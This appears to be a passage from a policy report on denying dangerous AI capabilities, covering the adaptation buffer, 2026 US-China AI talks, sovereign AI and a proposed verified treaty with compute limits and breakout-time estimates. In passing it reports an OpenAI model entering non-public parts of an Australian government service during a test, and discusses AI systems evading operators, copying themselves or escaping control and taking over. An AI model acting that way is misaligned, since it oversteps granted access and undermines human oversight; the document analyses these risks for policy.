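The rivals would also have less reason to hold models back, because as training got cheaper, outsiders could get the ability from a growing number of other suppliers. Each government would then be asking its citizens to accept more surveillance for a smaller benefit.

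Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) compares this prospect to the American attempt to control encryption. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

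The comparison with encryption is a good warning about the limits of software controls, but it is less useful for judging what happens when they fail. Encryption mostly protects people, so its spread did much more good than harm. A model that could help a novice start a pandemic would be different, and some people would accept a good deal of surveillance to prevent that. They would still have to explain how the surveillance could keep working as the equipment needed for such a model became common.

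### Using the time to prepare

Toner thinks governments should stop trying to deny such abilities indefinitely and prepare for their spread. She calls the time between an ability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences against it. UK AISI similarly describes the gap between open and closed models' hacking abilities as time for defenders to prepare.

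For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching the operators of power grids and other essential services about the attacks they will face and helping them change their practices. Developers could also use the best available models to build defensive tools before attackers get equally capable ones. For biology, she proposes screening DNA orders, monitoring outbreaks more closely, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She is not an expert in either field and offers these examples to show how much work is required.

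Bernardi and colleagues divide such measures into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, those that defend against it, and those that repair the damage. For example, international agreements to track down and prosecute cyberattackers might deter some of them from attacking a power grid, and software that finds and fixes flaws might stop an attack from succeeding. If the grid fails anyway, hospitals with backup generators can keep working while engineers who have practised restarting the grid restore power. These measures still help when controls fail, because none of them requires anyone to know who has a dangerous model.

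Denial can help by making the buffer longer. Suppose hospitals need a year to replace vulnerable software, but an open-weight model that can exploit it is likely to appear in six months. If governments persuade developers to wait another six months before publishing the model, the hospitals can finish in time. Toner supports limited delays like this. She also wants better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, so that defenders can start earlier. By 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because companies' tests showed that models were close to being able to do this.

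Toner's dispute with supporters of non-proliferation is therefore partly about how long they expect it to last. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous models from rogue actors permanently. But she finds that many other supporters, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to prepare. Her own view is close to this.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that most measures against proliferation make society less resilient in the long run. If only a few companies are allowed to offer capable models, many products will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in all the products that use it. In a 2026 essay, they warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could make denial fail suddenly, and that the damage would be greater if governments had relied on denial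 and neglected other defences.

These are good reasons not to rely on denial alone, but they do not rule out a short delay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary tests before a model's release could help defenders prepare if done well.

### When defenders run out of time

Preparation works only if defenders can use the time better than attackers can use the new model. Kapoor and Narayanan are hopeful about this in cybersecurity. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to the systems they test.

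Even when defenders find a flaw first, they may leave users exposed by repairing it in public. The code of the web browser Firefox is public, and its developers publish security fixes before the corresponding update reaches users. According to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used those fixes to work out how to exploit the flaws in six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

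Polls in June and September 2026, summarised in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and a survey of individuals is a poor way to measure the risk of a rare attack on a power grid.

A biological attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master practical techniques, so defenders have several chances to stop an attack. But some of the most useful biological defences, such as a universal flu vaccine, could take much longer to develop than the few months by which open models trail closed ones. A longer delay helps more in biology than in software, where companies can often issue a fix within days.

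Governments may also waste the time they have. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, which the American federal government has become bad at. Denial is politically easier because the executive can act by itself to impose it on a few companies. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harm was widely understood. AI could require several such responses at once, and some of the damage might be irreversible.

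Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly. Society might have to deal with several new kinds of attack, economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis within a few years. Researchers might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

Tadepalli's work suggests that these problems could occur together. He studies whether AI systems could speed up AI research so much that progress kept accelerating without more chips or human researchers. This happened in 49% of his simulations, though he says that figure is not an estimate of its probability. The result depended most on how quickly AI becomes more efficient. The acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Rapid efficiency gains would also let outsiders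 catch up sooner, so defenders might have the least time when new dangers were arriving fastest. Ho suggests that progress might be slowed because many improvements may help only in larger training runs, which need more chips.

### Holding back the frontier

Toner does not apply her argument to controls aimed at the frontier. She considers export controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Results from Mertens and colleagues support her, since they imply that a country without enough compute will fall behind at the frontier even if it has good methods. Falling costs do less to undermine this kind of denial, because a rival that reaches each new ability three years late remains three years behind, even though it may eventually have all of today's abilities.

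She also makes an exception for the danger that AI systems could escape human control and take over. People have often adapted to criminals having new tools, but they have no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this is the right way to think about AI, but *AI as Normal Technology* concedes that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open releases, might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

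Denying chips to outsiders would remove that danger only temporarily, because the ability to escape human control is also a fixed capability. If a leading laboratory built a model that could escape, and the compute needed then fell tenfold a year, developers with a thousandth of the laboratory's compute could build one three years later. Capping the leading states' own training would have the same problem. Barnett expects that governments would have to restrict AI research as well as training to hold progress back for more than a few months.

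## Whether the United States, China and excluded states would accept it

Denial lasts longest when every capable supplier takes part, so the United States and China would have to practise it together, and most other countries would have to tolerate it. Rivals ought to find it easy to agree on, because neither has to admit the other's inspectors. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits between May and November 2026, which provides an early test of this idea.

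### What the two governments agreed in 2026

| Meeting | What officials discussed | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | A protocol to keep AI models from non-state actors, according to the US side | Both governments confirmed that they would hold a dialogue on AI |
| New York, 20 September | An American proposal that each side notify the other of AI incidents | The two sides agreed to keep talking |
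| Washington, 23–25 September | The same proposal, and regular talks on AI | Both governments announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | An understanding, according to the US side, with no details of how it would work |

Only the May protocol was about outsiders. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said after the Beijing summit that the two countries would agree on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) compares this with the Chinese response. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which commits China to much less than Bessent described.

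By September the American proposal had changed. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues. The negotiators left chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

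The presidents met in Washington a few days later. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls AI "super intelligence" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The dialogue is therefore about AI in general, and the term does not imply that the two governments have agreed on anything about machines far more capable than people.

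China's official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel but no protocol on non-state actors. It also records that both presidents want Iran to keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, whereas on AI they named no country, group or capability to restrict.

The account of the November understanding comes from an interview Bessent gave CNBC on his return from Shenzhen. He said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The understanding covers how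 the two armed forces use their own AI, so it would not prevent anyone from obtaining a model.

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but Bessent's account in the Reuters report includes nothing so broad. The two governments have announced a dialogue and an incident channel, and one of them has described a shared view on military AI. They have not announced an AI treaty or a joint promise to deny AI to third parties.

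The protocol of May had become an exchange of views by September. Nobody had proposed inspections, so fear of inspectors cannot explain the change. This counts against the idea that rivals will readily agree to deny AI to others if they don't have to accept inspections. But six months is a short time in diplomacy, and the dialogue could still produce a protocol. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

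### What an incident channel could do

The channel could help against proliferation in one situation, when criminals have stolen the weights of a dangerous model from an American laboratory. The United States could tell China what to look for, and the two governments could search for the copy without opening their laboratories to each other. But the warning would come after the theft, and a government might prefer to hide the theft to avoid embarrassment.

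It is also unclear whether the channel would cover a theft. The governments have not explained which incidents are serious enough for it or what each side would disclose (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November they still had not announced who would staff it or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Christopher LaRoche, cited in the EconoTimes article, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

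An incident from June shows how that might happen. During an internal test, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would have seen an American system inside a government computer and wanted to know quickly whether anyone had sent it. A hotline would help with that, but it only prevents misunderstandings between two states that both have the technology.

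### How much to ask of the talks

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want the dialogue between the United States and China to stay modest. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test whether models can help with hacking or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and whether model errors could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. They might agree on red lines and limits on releasing models later, once they trust each other a little more.

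Their precedent is a 2024 declaration in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already thought this wise for its own reasons, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. Bessent's account of the November understanding fits that pattern.

Even modest talks can go wrong. The United States sent technical experts to an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

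Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes a similar proposal in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). He calls it "AI safety in parallel" and contrasts it with more ambitious ideas such as a non-proliferation treaty for AI. Each country would reduce the risks from its own systems because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. In talks, the two countries could share methods and learn whether the other side understood a danger well enough to act on it.

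He accepts that a method of testing for a dangerous ability can be close to a method of creating it. As a rule of thumb, he would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

Parallel work suits dangers that come from a country's own systems, such as a model that evades its operators. It is weaker against proliferation, because one careless supplier in either country can undo the other country's restraint. Sheehan's talks could still help by changing what officials believe. Chinese regulators who had watched a test in which a model guided a novice through making a pathogen might decide for themselves that nobody should publish the model. They already require developers to register and test models, so they probably have the means to stop a release.

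Others want the talks to produce limits. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes the governments will define red lines on matters including biosecurity, model theft and use by non-state actors. His proposal is the closest of these to Bessent's protocol. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote both men, think this asks too much of the coming talks.

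McGuire's proposal would also be much harder to police than Triolo's, because it would limit what the leading states themselves may build, and each would want to check that the other was complying. McGuire would keep export controls out of the safety talks while tightening them to preserve the largest possible American lead. Beijing seems unlikely to accept limits on its models from a government that is also cutting its supply of chips.

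The sharpest opposition to any agreement comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign rules and break them while American courts hold American companies to them. They also think arms control cannot work for a technology with so many uses. The same model might do legal work, write scam emails and help to design a protein all in one day, and inspectors would find nothing different in the inventory. (Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the passage containing this argument, and the two authors edited it.)

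One proposal would have the United States act alone to deny AI to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, then press its allies to follow. The controls would cover chips, rented computing, software and the movement of skilled people. The proposal cites estimates that the West's control of these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that counting chips cannot show what a model is for. But their policy also requires a lot of counting, because it covers chips that buyers already have, and their own examples of smuggling and remote access show how badly the tracking works. Denial can survive some leaks, so it is less vulnerable than a treaty, which may collapse over one. The larger problem is that their plan makes China a target of non-proliferation, which would leave Washington with nobody to work with on the open models that Chinese companies publish.

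### The same controls serve two purposes

American officials use chip controls both to keep computing power from dangerous groups and to stay ahead of China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Later that week Bessent said that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using. He saw no conflict between this and the understanding on military AI.

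China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in September that a fair relationship means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", and asked Washington to treat Chinese companies fairly, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was speaking of relations in general, but chip controls designed to preserve an American lead are a clear example of what he objected to.

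The January rule on the H200 has provisions that serve different purposes. It requires Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, which could help keep computing power from criminals. It also caps sales to China at half of what American customers receive. The cap limits how much computing Chinese companies can buy, but it has almost no value against terrorists, who need only a handful of chips. Beijing could accept the customer checks without accepting the cap, and might even want similar checks at home. But as long as one rule contains both, an official in Beijing who argues for the checks also has to defend the cap.

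Access to American models is divided in the same way. In April Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because of its skill at finding software flaws, and offered it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. By July the programme covered 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's head had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Before the May summit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). China is among the countries excluded from the most capable American models, whereas both Cold War superpowers were among the states that controlled the spread of nuclear weapons.

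Restrictions on open-weight models would be hard for China to accept. Almost all of China's models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander explain that Chinese developers publish them to become part of the technology that people use at home and abroad. They expect Beijing to see pressure for restrictions as a way of holding back Chinese competitors. Washington itself praised the "geostrategic value" of open models in its July 2025 AI plan, so the request would also seem odd coming from the United States. Neither country changed course in 2026. The White House decided against a ban in the summer, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, two weeks before the Shenzhen summit.

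Chip controls may encourage such releases. A Chinese company with too few chips to serve foreign customers over the internet can win them by letting them run the model on their own machines. Suppose the expected harm to China from a dangerous model's spread is 10 and the gain from publishing it is 3. Publishing is then worthwhile only if outsiders have more than a 70% chance of getting the capability elsewhere. If a shortage of chips raises the gain to 6, that threshold falls to 40%.

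The United States and China do cooperate against criminals in other areas. According to Xinhua's list of September results, their police had jointly solved several cases involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals for making them, and had arrested dozens of suspects. Each side had to share names and details of shipments, but did not have to inspect the other's chemical industry. Cooperation against people who try to buy synthetic DNA or rent computing for an attack could work in much the same way. It would be easier than an agreement on open models because neither government expects to gain a technological advantage by selling to criminals, and because police can intercept a shipment but can't recall a model that has already been downloaded.

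A narrow rule has the best chance of being accepted, such as the ban Hendrycks and colleagues propose on publishing models with expert skill in virology. It would bind American and Chinese developers equally, and each government could test the other's published models without on-site inspections. China would lose little influence abroad, since few foreign customers choose a model for its skill in virology.

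### What excluded states would give up

Most countries took no part in these talks. If the United States and China did agree to deny others advanced AI, they would need other governments to guard the laboratories in their own countries, keep chips from smugglers and perhaps let foreign officials count the chips in their data centres.

Other governments have some reasons to help. A pandemic that began with a stolen model would reach them too, and many have weaker hospitals and fewer vaccine factories than the superpowers. They also need imported chips, which gives the exporting states leverage. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Sedensky, suggested that other countries might copy the notification mechanism, which connects only Washington and Beijing. Australia would have a use for one because the OpenAI model entered its statistics service.

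How much a state loses depends on what the leading powers deny it. Most countries would lose almost nothing from a ban on publishing models that can help make pathogens. Limits on the number of chips a country may import would slow its companies, universities and armed forces while the United States and China kept building. When the Biden administration proposed such quotas in January 2025, many countries in the middle tier had done nothing to suggest that they would arm terrorists, so they could reasonably conclude that the purpose was to keep them behind.

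Excluded states would expect something in return, just as the countries that renounced nuclear weapons got help with nuclear energy. The obvious offer is to let them use advanced models over the internet without having the weights. China made a different offer in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, along with a plan that promises technology sharing. Members of the G7 have suggested a coalition led by the United States to shape AI rules. The international network of AI safety institutes, founded in 2024, does not include China.

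Competing offers get the excluded states better terms but make it harder to deny them the technology. A government that dislikes America's conditions can turn to China, and each supplier has reason to relax its terms to avoid losing a partner. Dodge and Hochberg regard the Chinese proposal as a way for Beijing to write the rules and speed up the spread of technology to itself and its friends. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for peaceful nuclear work, whose technology and trained staff sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. The comparison applies best to shared weights, chips and training methods. A state that only sends questions to a foreign model cannot keep the model, though it may use the answers to train an imitation.

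### Access that a supplier can switch off

The same feature makes the offer unattractive, because a supplier that can cut off a terrorist can also cut off a government ministry. The June 2026 directive cut off allied governments without warning. Two weeks after the United States lifted the controls on Fable 5, the more capable Mythos 5 was still available only to approved users in the United States, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

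Suppose foreign access is worth *a* to a country each year, the best alternative under its own control is worth *b* after its costs, and a sudden cut-off would do damage *L*. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off in any year, the country does better with its own system when

p > (a − b) / L

With *a* at 10, *b* at 6 and *L* at 40, it should switch once it puts the risk above 10% a year. If better open models raise *b* to 8, the threshold falls to 5%. These numbers are invented, but the smaller the gap between open and closed models, the less a country gives up by leaving the better service, and the lower the risk that justifies switching.

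Governments call the alternative sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can keep running regardless of what a foreign company or government decides. Countries can have this independence to varying degrees.

| What the country relies on | What foreign suppliers can still withhold |
|---|---|
| A foreign model over the internet | The whole service, at once |
| An open-weight model on imported chips | Newer models and replacement chips |
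| Its own model, trained on imported chips | Replacement chips |
| Its own model on its own chips | Chipmaking tools and materials |

An open-weight model is by far the cheapest protection. At $35,000 a chip, including its share of the server, the eight chips for one copy of Beam cost about $280,000, and the roughly 10,500 that Reflection used for the main part of Beam's post-training would cost about $370 million. Training a similar model would also require paying for staff, electricity and failed experiments. Many governments could afford that, although nearly all of them would be unable to make advanced chips.

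Dodge and Hochberg think any state that wants to be a great power will need its own advanced AI for economic and military purposes, and would build it even if access to foreign AI were perfectly reliable. Reliability probably matters more to smaller countries, which have no such ambitions. Many may pay for the best foreign model and keep an open one in reserve.

A reserve of this kind does not harm non-proliferation as long as the model itself is harmless, and most open models cannot do anything that a government would want to deny to others. But a country that trains its own model becomes another place from which thieves can steal weights and another possible source of open releases. Beam's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a dangerous capability first appeared in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute needed for it fell tenfold a year, a national project of Beam's size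 could reach it about a year and a half later, or about three years later if the compute needed fell threefold a year. If denial frightens more countries into training models, it therefore adds suppliers who will later have to be persuaded to hold back.

A supplier could make its offer more attractive by promising not to withdraw it without notice. In the example, if a month's notice halved the damage from a cut-off, the country would tolerate a risk of 20% a year instead of 10%. The notice would apply only when a government wanted to end service to a whole country, so companies could still block an individual customer immediately for abuse. But such a promise would have constrained Lutnick in June. He feared that foreign military intelligence might use Anthropic's models, and because spies can pose as ordinary customers, a month's notice would have given them another month of access too.

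## Combining non-proliferation with a verified agreement

A government that fears losing access to foreign AI would be safer with chips on its own soil than with a supplier's promise of access. Under a verified agreement, it could have those chips if it let inspectors monitor their use. The most detailed plan for this exchange is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. They want states to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers know how to make it safe.

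### What members accept and non-members face

The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate monitoring, and each government would also keep watching the other through its own intelligence agencies.

No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and existing models may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who see the code and data and allow only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

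Beam's pre-training used more than three times as much compute as the upper limit allows, and Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much. The agreement would therefore end frontier training, though people could keep using the models they have. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, and because better methods will make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute.

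Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be housed in a declared and monitored site. At half their top speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach the reporting limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore exceed the reporting limit undetected, but breaking the ban would be impractical. Article V gives members 120 days to find and declare every larger cluster, although the smallest of these are expected to take up to two years, according to an appendix.

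| Subject | Rule for members | Treatment of non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Inspectors approve runs above 10²² FLOP, and runs above 10²⁴ are illegal | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack as a last resort, if they try to build superintelligence |
| New chips | Inspectors follow them from the factory to the data centre | Members normally refuse to sell |
| Chipmaking tools | Sales need American and Chinese consent | Members normally refuse to sell |
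| Research | No work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Members may not fund, teach, host or equip such work |
| Leaving | A year's notice, and surrender of large clusters and chipmaking tools | Does not apply |

The agreement would limit research because many improvements in AI methods come from experiments too small for chip controls to catch. Inspectors would check compliance through interviews and resident auditors.

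Members could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion without showing whether the country had broken the agreement, much as Saddam Hussein's refusals did.

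### Countries that stay out

One reckless country outside the agreement could make everyone else's restraint pointless. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let others carry on, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

MIRI answers that most holdouts would lack the chips. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control every step of chip production, including the supply of the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The chips that holdouts already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

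The coalition would also try to make membership worthwhile. Members would get access to its computing clusters, and poorer members would get help with the cost of monitoring. Members would ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that companies would gain little by moving outside the coalition. Former AI developers would receive funded jobs in safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. Taiwan, which most countries do not recognise as a state, could take part through a special arrangement, as it already does with the IAEA.

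Combining non-proliferation with a verified agreement is a good approach for most countries, provided China joins. China is the main destination for smuggled chips today, and joining would open it to inspection. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a rival with its own chip industry. Even if China joined, MIRI accepts that researchers in non-member states could keep finding training methods that need less computing power, which over many years might cancel the coalition's advantage in chips.

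A reader of another MIRI essay asked how the agreement would stop a Latin American drug cartel with money and an interest in unusual weapons. Scher replied that governments would deny it chips and that few people have the necessary skills, though some of them might defect. The training rules would not in practice constrain the cartel, so the coalition would have to rely on denying it chips and on police work.

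### A path in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the agreement all at once, and sketch one path that might lead to it. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and each would start tracking its domestic chips and funding verification research. Next they would notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and data centres. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and jointly test ways of monitoring chips. The full agreement would follow. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that an alarming accident or strong public demand might produce the political will.

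The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is an early step on this path, but neither government has promised to give notice of training runs. Non-proliferation starts sooner, since the draft's immediate steps include keeping advanced chip production in a small group of countries and protecting AI projects against theft.

Small steps could also become an excuse for delay. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the plan from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, acknowledges that governments might prefer measures that only keep a later halt possible. It advises against limiting action to such measures because the danger may not become much clearer until it is too late.

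### How denial makes inspection easier

Every state with large clusters is another state to inspect. If each member insisted on inspecting every other member separately, two members would need two inspection programmes and six would need 30. An international body can divide the work, but inspectors still have to visit the sites. A country with very few chips needs much less inspection and is also a poor place for a member to hide forbidden research.

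Denial also lengthens breakout time, which is how long an actor needs to reach a forbidden capability after starting to break the rules. The table uses the draft's assumption about chip speed and adds a training run the size of Grok 4's.

| Chips (equivalent to H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
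| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years |

Better training methods would shorten all these times. Even so, a state with 1,000 chips would leave the others years to respond, whereas one with 100,000 could expel its inspectors and finish the larger run in two months. The agreement requires a year's notice before leaving, but that would not restrain a government that was ready to break it.

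Export controls can keep breakout times long for smaller states, but the United States and China would still have short ones. Scher and colleagues note that destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout times to a decade or more. They rejected this because the world would lose the use of today's AI. Their draft instead allows limits on yearly chip production, and mentions that the two governments could install switches to disable each other's clusters.

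Controls on smuggling help inspectors to keep an accurate count of chips. The calculation resembles the IAEA's accounts for nuclear material:

undeclared chips = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that factories have made 20 million chips, members have declared 19.5 million, and inspectors have watched 200,000 being destroyed. That leaves 300,000 unaccounted for. If the production figure could be wrong by 2%, or 400,000 chips, the inspectors can't tell whether any are missing. Sales records reduce this uncertainty, but not for smuggled chips.

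In a MIRI essay, Scher guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would go uncounted. With 10,000, the owner could repeat Grok 4's training in about 19 months; with 500,000, it would take 12 days if the owner could connect all the chips. A single site with more than about 10,000 would be hard to hide from intelligence agencies, so a large secret stock would probably have to be split among multiple sites. Scher thinks the number is probably low enough, but the top of his range is worryingly high.

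Finally, denial can give engineers time to develop the checks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that monitoring features able to resist a hostile state would take two to five years to develop. They think owners could then retrofit existing chips within one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

Export controls could give governments time to prepare verification, but the leading laboratories would use the same years to build stronger models. It is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. If a laboratory creates an AI system that can do AI research by itself, inspectors will have to monitor what models are doing, even on small clusters. The extra time is therefore useful only if the checks are ready before such a system exists.

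### What governments cannot undo

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI and gains from running models for longer; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of its weights; release of a model that can run and copy itself without human help |
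| Difficult | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new chip production; training across many small sites; failure of research limits; dependence on AI; a war or a wider spread of AI powers |
| Possible | Tampering with chip monitors; political influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; weak enforcement |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the contrast between models and diplomacy is convincing, because a government can later admit inspectors it turned away but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

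Even a model that never leaves the laboratory would be hard to delete completely. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and engineers save older versions during training. Nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme measures against a released model that could spread by itself, such as setting off electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet, but doubts that even these would be certain to work.

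The table also describes a vicious circle in which large numbers of untracked chips make states more likely to refuse verification, and refusal makes the chips still harder to track. Barnett therefore wants governments to sell chipmaking tools only to places likely to accept inspection later.

Denial therefore has some value even for a government that has not decided whether it wants an agreement, because it keeps that option open. But it does little about the first three entries in the top row, which are most likely to come from the leading states' own laboratories.

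### More confidence, but no check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* includes three non-proliferation measures meant to make secret AI research harder. Governments would stop developers from creating models that can do AI research, keep any such models from spreading, and guard the best methods and training data. A secret project that could not get such a model would still have to recruit human experts.

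These measures make cheating less likely without revealing whether anyone is cheating. Let *p* be the chance that a rival has a secret project, and *d* the chance that an inspection would find it. If the inspection finds nothing, and inspections never raise false alarms, the remaining chance is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose a government puts *p* at 20%. If denial halves the chance that such a project could get started, the estimate falls to 10%. If instead an inspection with an 80% chance of detecting such a project finds nothing, the estimate falls from 20% to about 5%. With both, it falls to about 2%.

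Inspectors can also return to check whether a rival is still complying. Withholding a method from the rival allows no such repeated check, because the rival may have stolen or reinvented it and the other side would have no way to notice. Scher writes that securing methods and data would delay secret projects at first but give no continuing assurance that they had not advanced.

One of the three measures, stopping developers from creating AI systems that can do AI research, needs its own checks. Scher suggests that states might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and cap its score on tests of AI research. Inspectors would have to examine the data and test the model, but nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

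### When denial gets in the way

The draft makes denial a reason to join, since a state that signs can buy chips. American controls on China carry no such offer.

Suppose a state values free access to chips at 10 and puts the burden of limits and inspections at 4, so joining an agreement that gives it free access is worth 6. If controls leave it with chips worth only 3, it does better to join. If it expects the controls to continue after it signs, joining is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and it stays out. If it spends some years building a chip industry whose chips are worth 7, it stays out even if signing would end the controls. The threat of denial is therefore most useful in bargaining before the rival can make good enough chips itself.

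A Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia because of American chip controls has more reason to buy from Huawei, and every sale helps pay for a supply chain that foreign inspectors know less about. Controls on chipmaking tools have the opposite effect, because they slow that supply chain's growth. China wanted its own chip industry before the American controls began in 2022, so the controls are not the only cause of its efforts to build one.

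Under the draft, members could buy chips fairly freely, but the United States and China would each have a veto over sales of chipmaking tools. This is because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them long after a state has left the agreement. Controls on tools fit better with a later agreement than controls on chips do.

Export bans can also make a rival's chips harder to count. If a supplier legally sells a million chips and loses track of 1% of them, inspectors have 10,000 to look for. If it bans the sale and smugglers deliver 300,000, inspectors may have to look for all of them. The ban still leaves the rival with 700,000 fewer chips, so it is the better policy for someone who expects a race but the worse one for someone who expects an agreement. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their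 share of the total.

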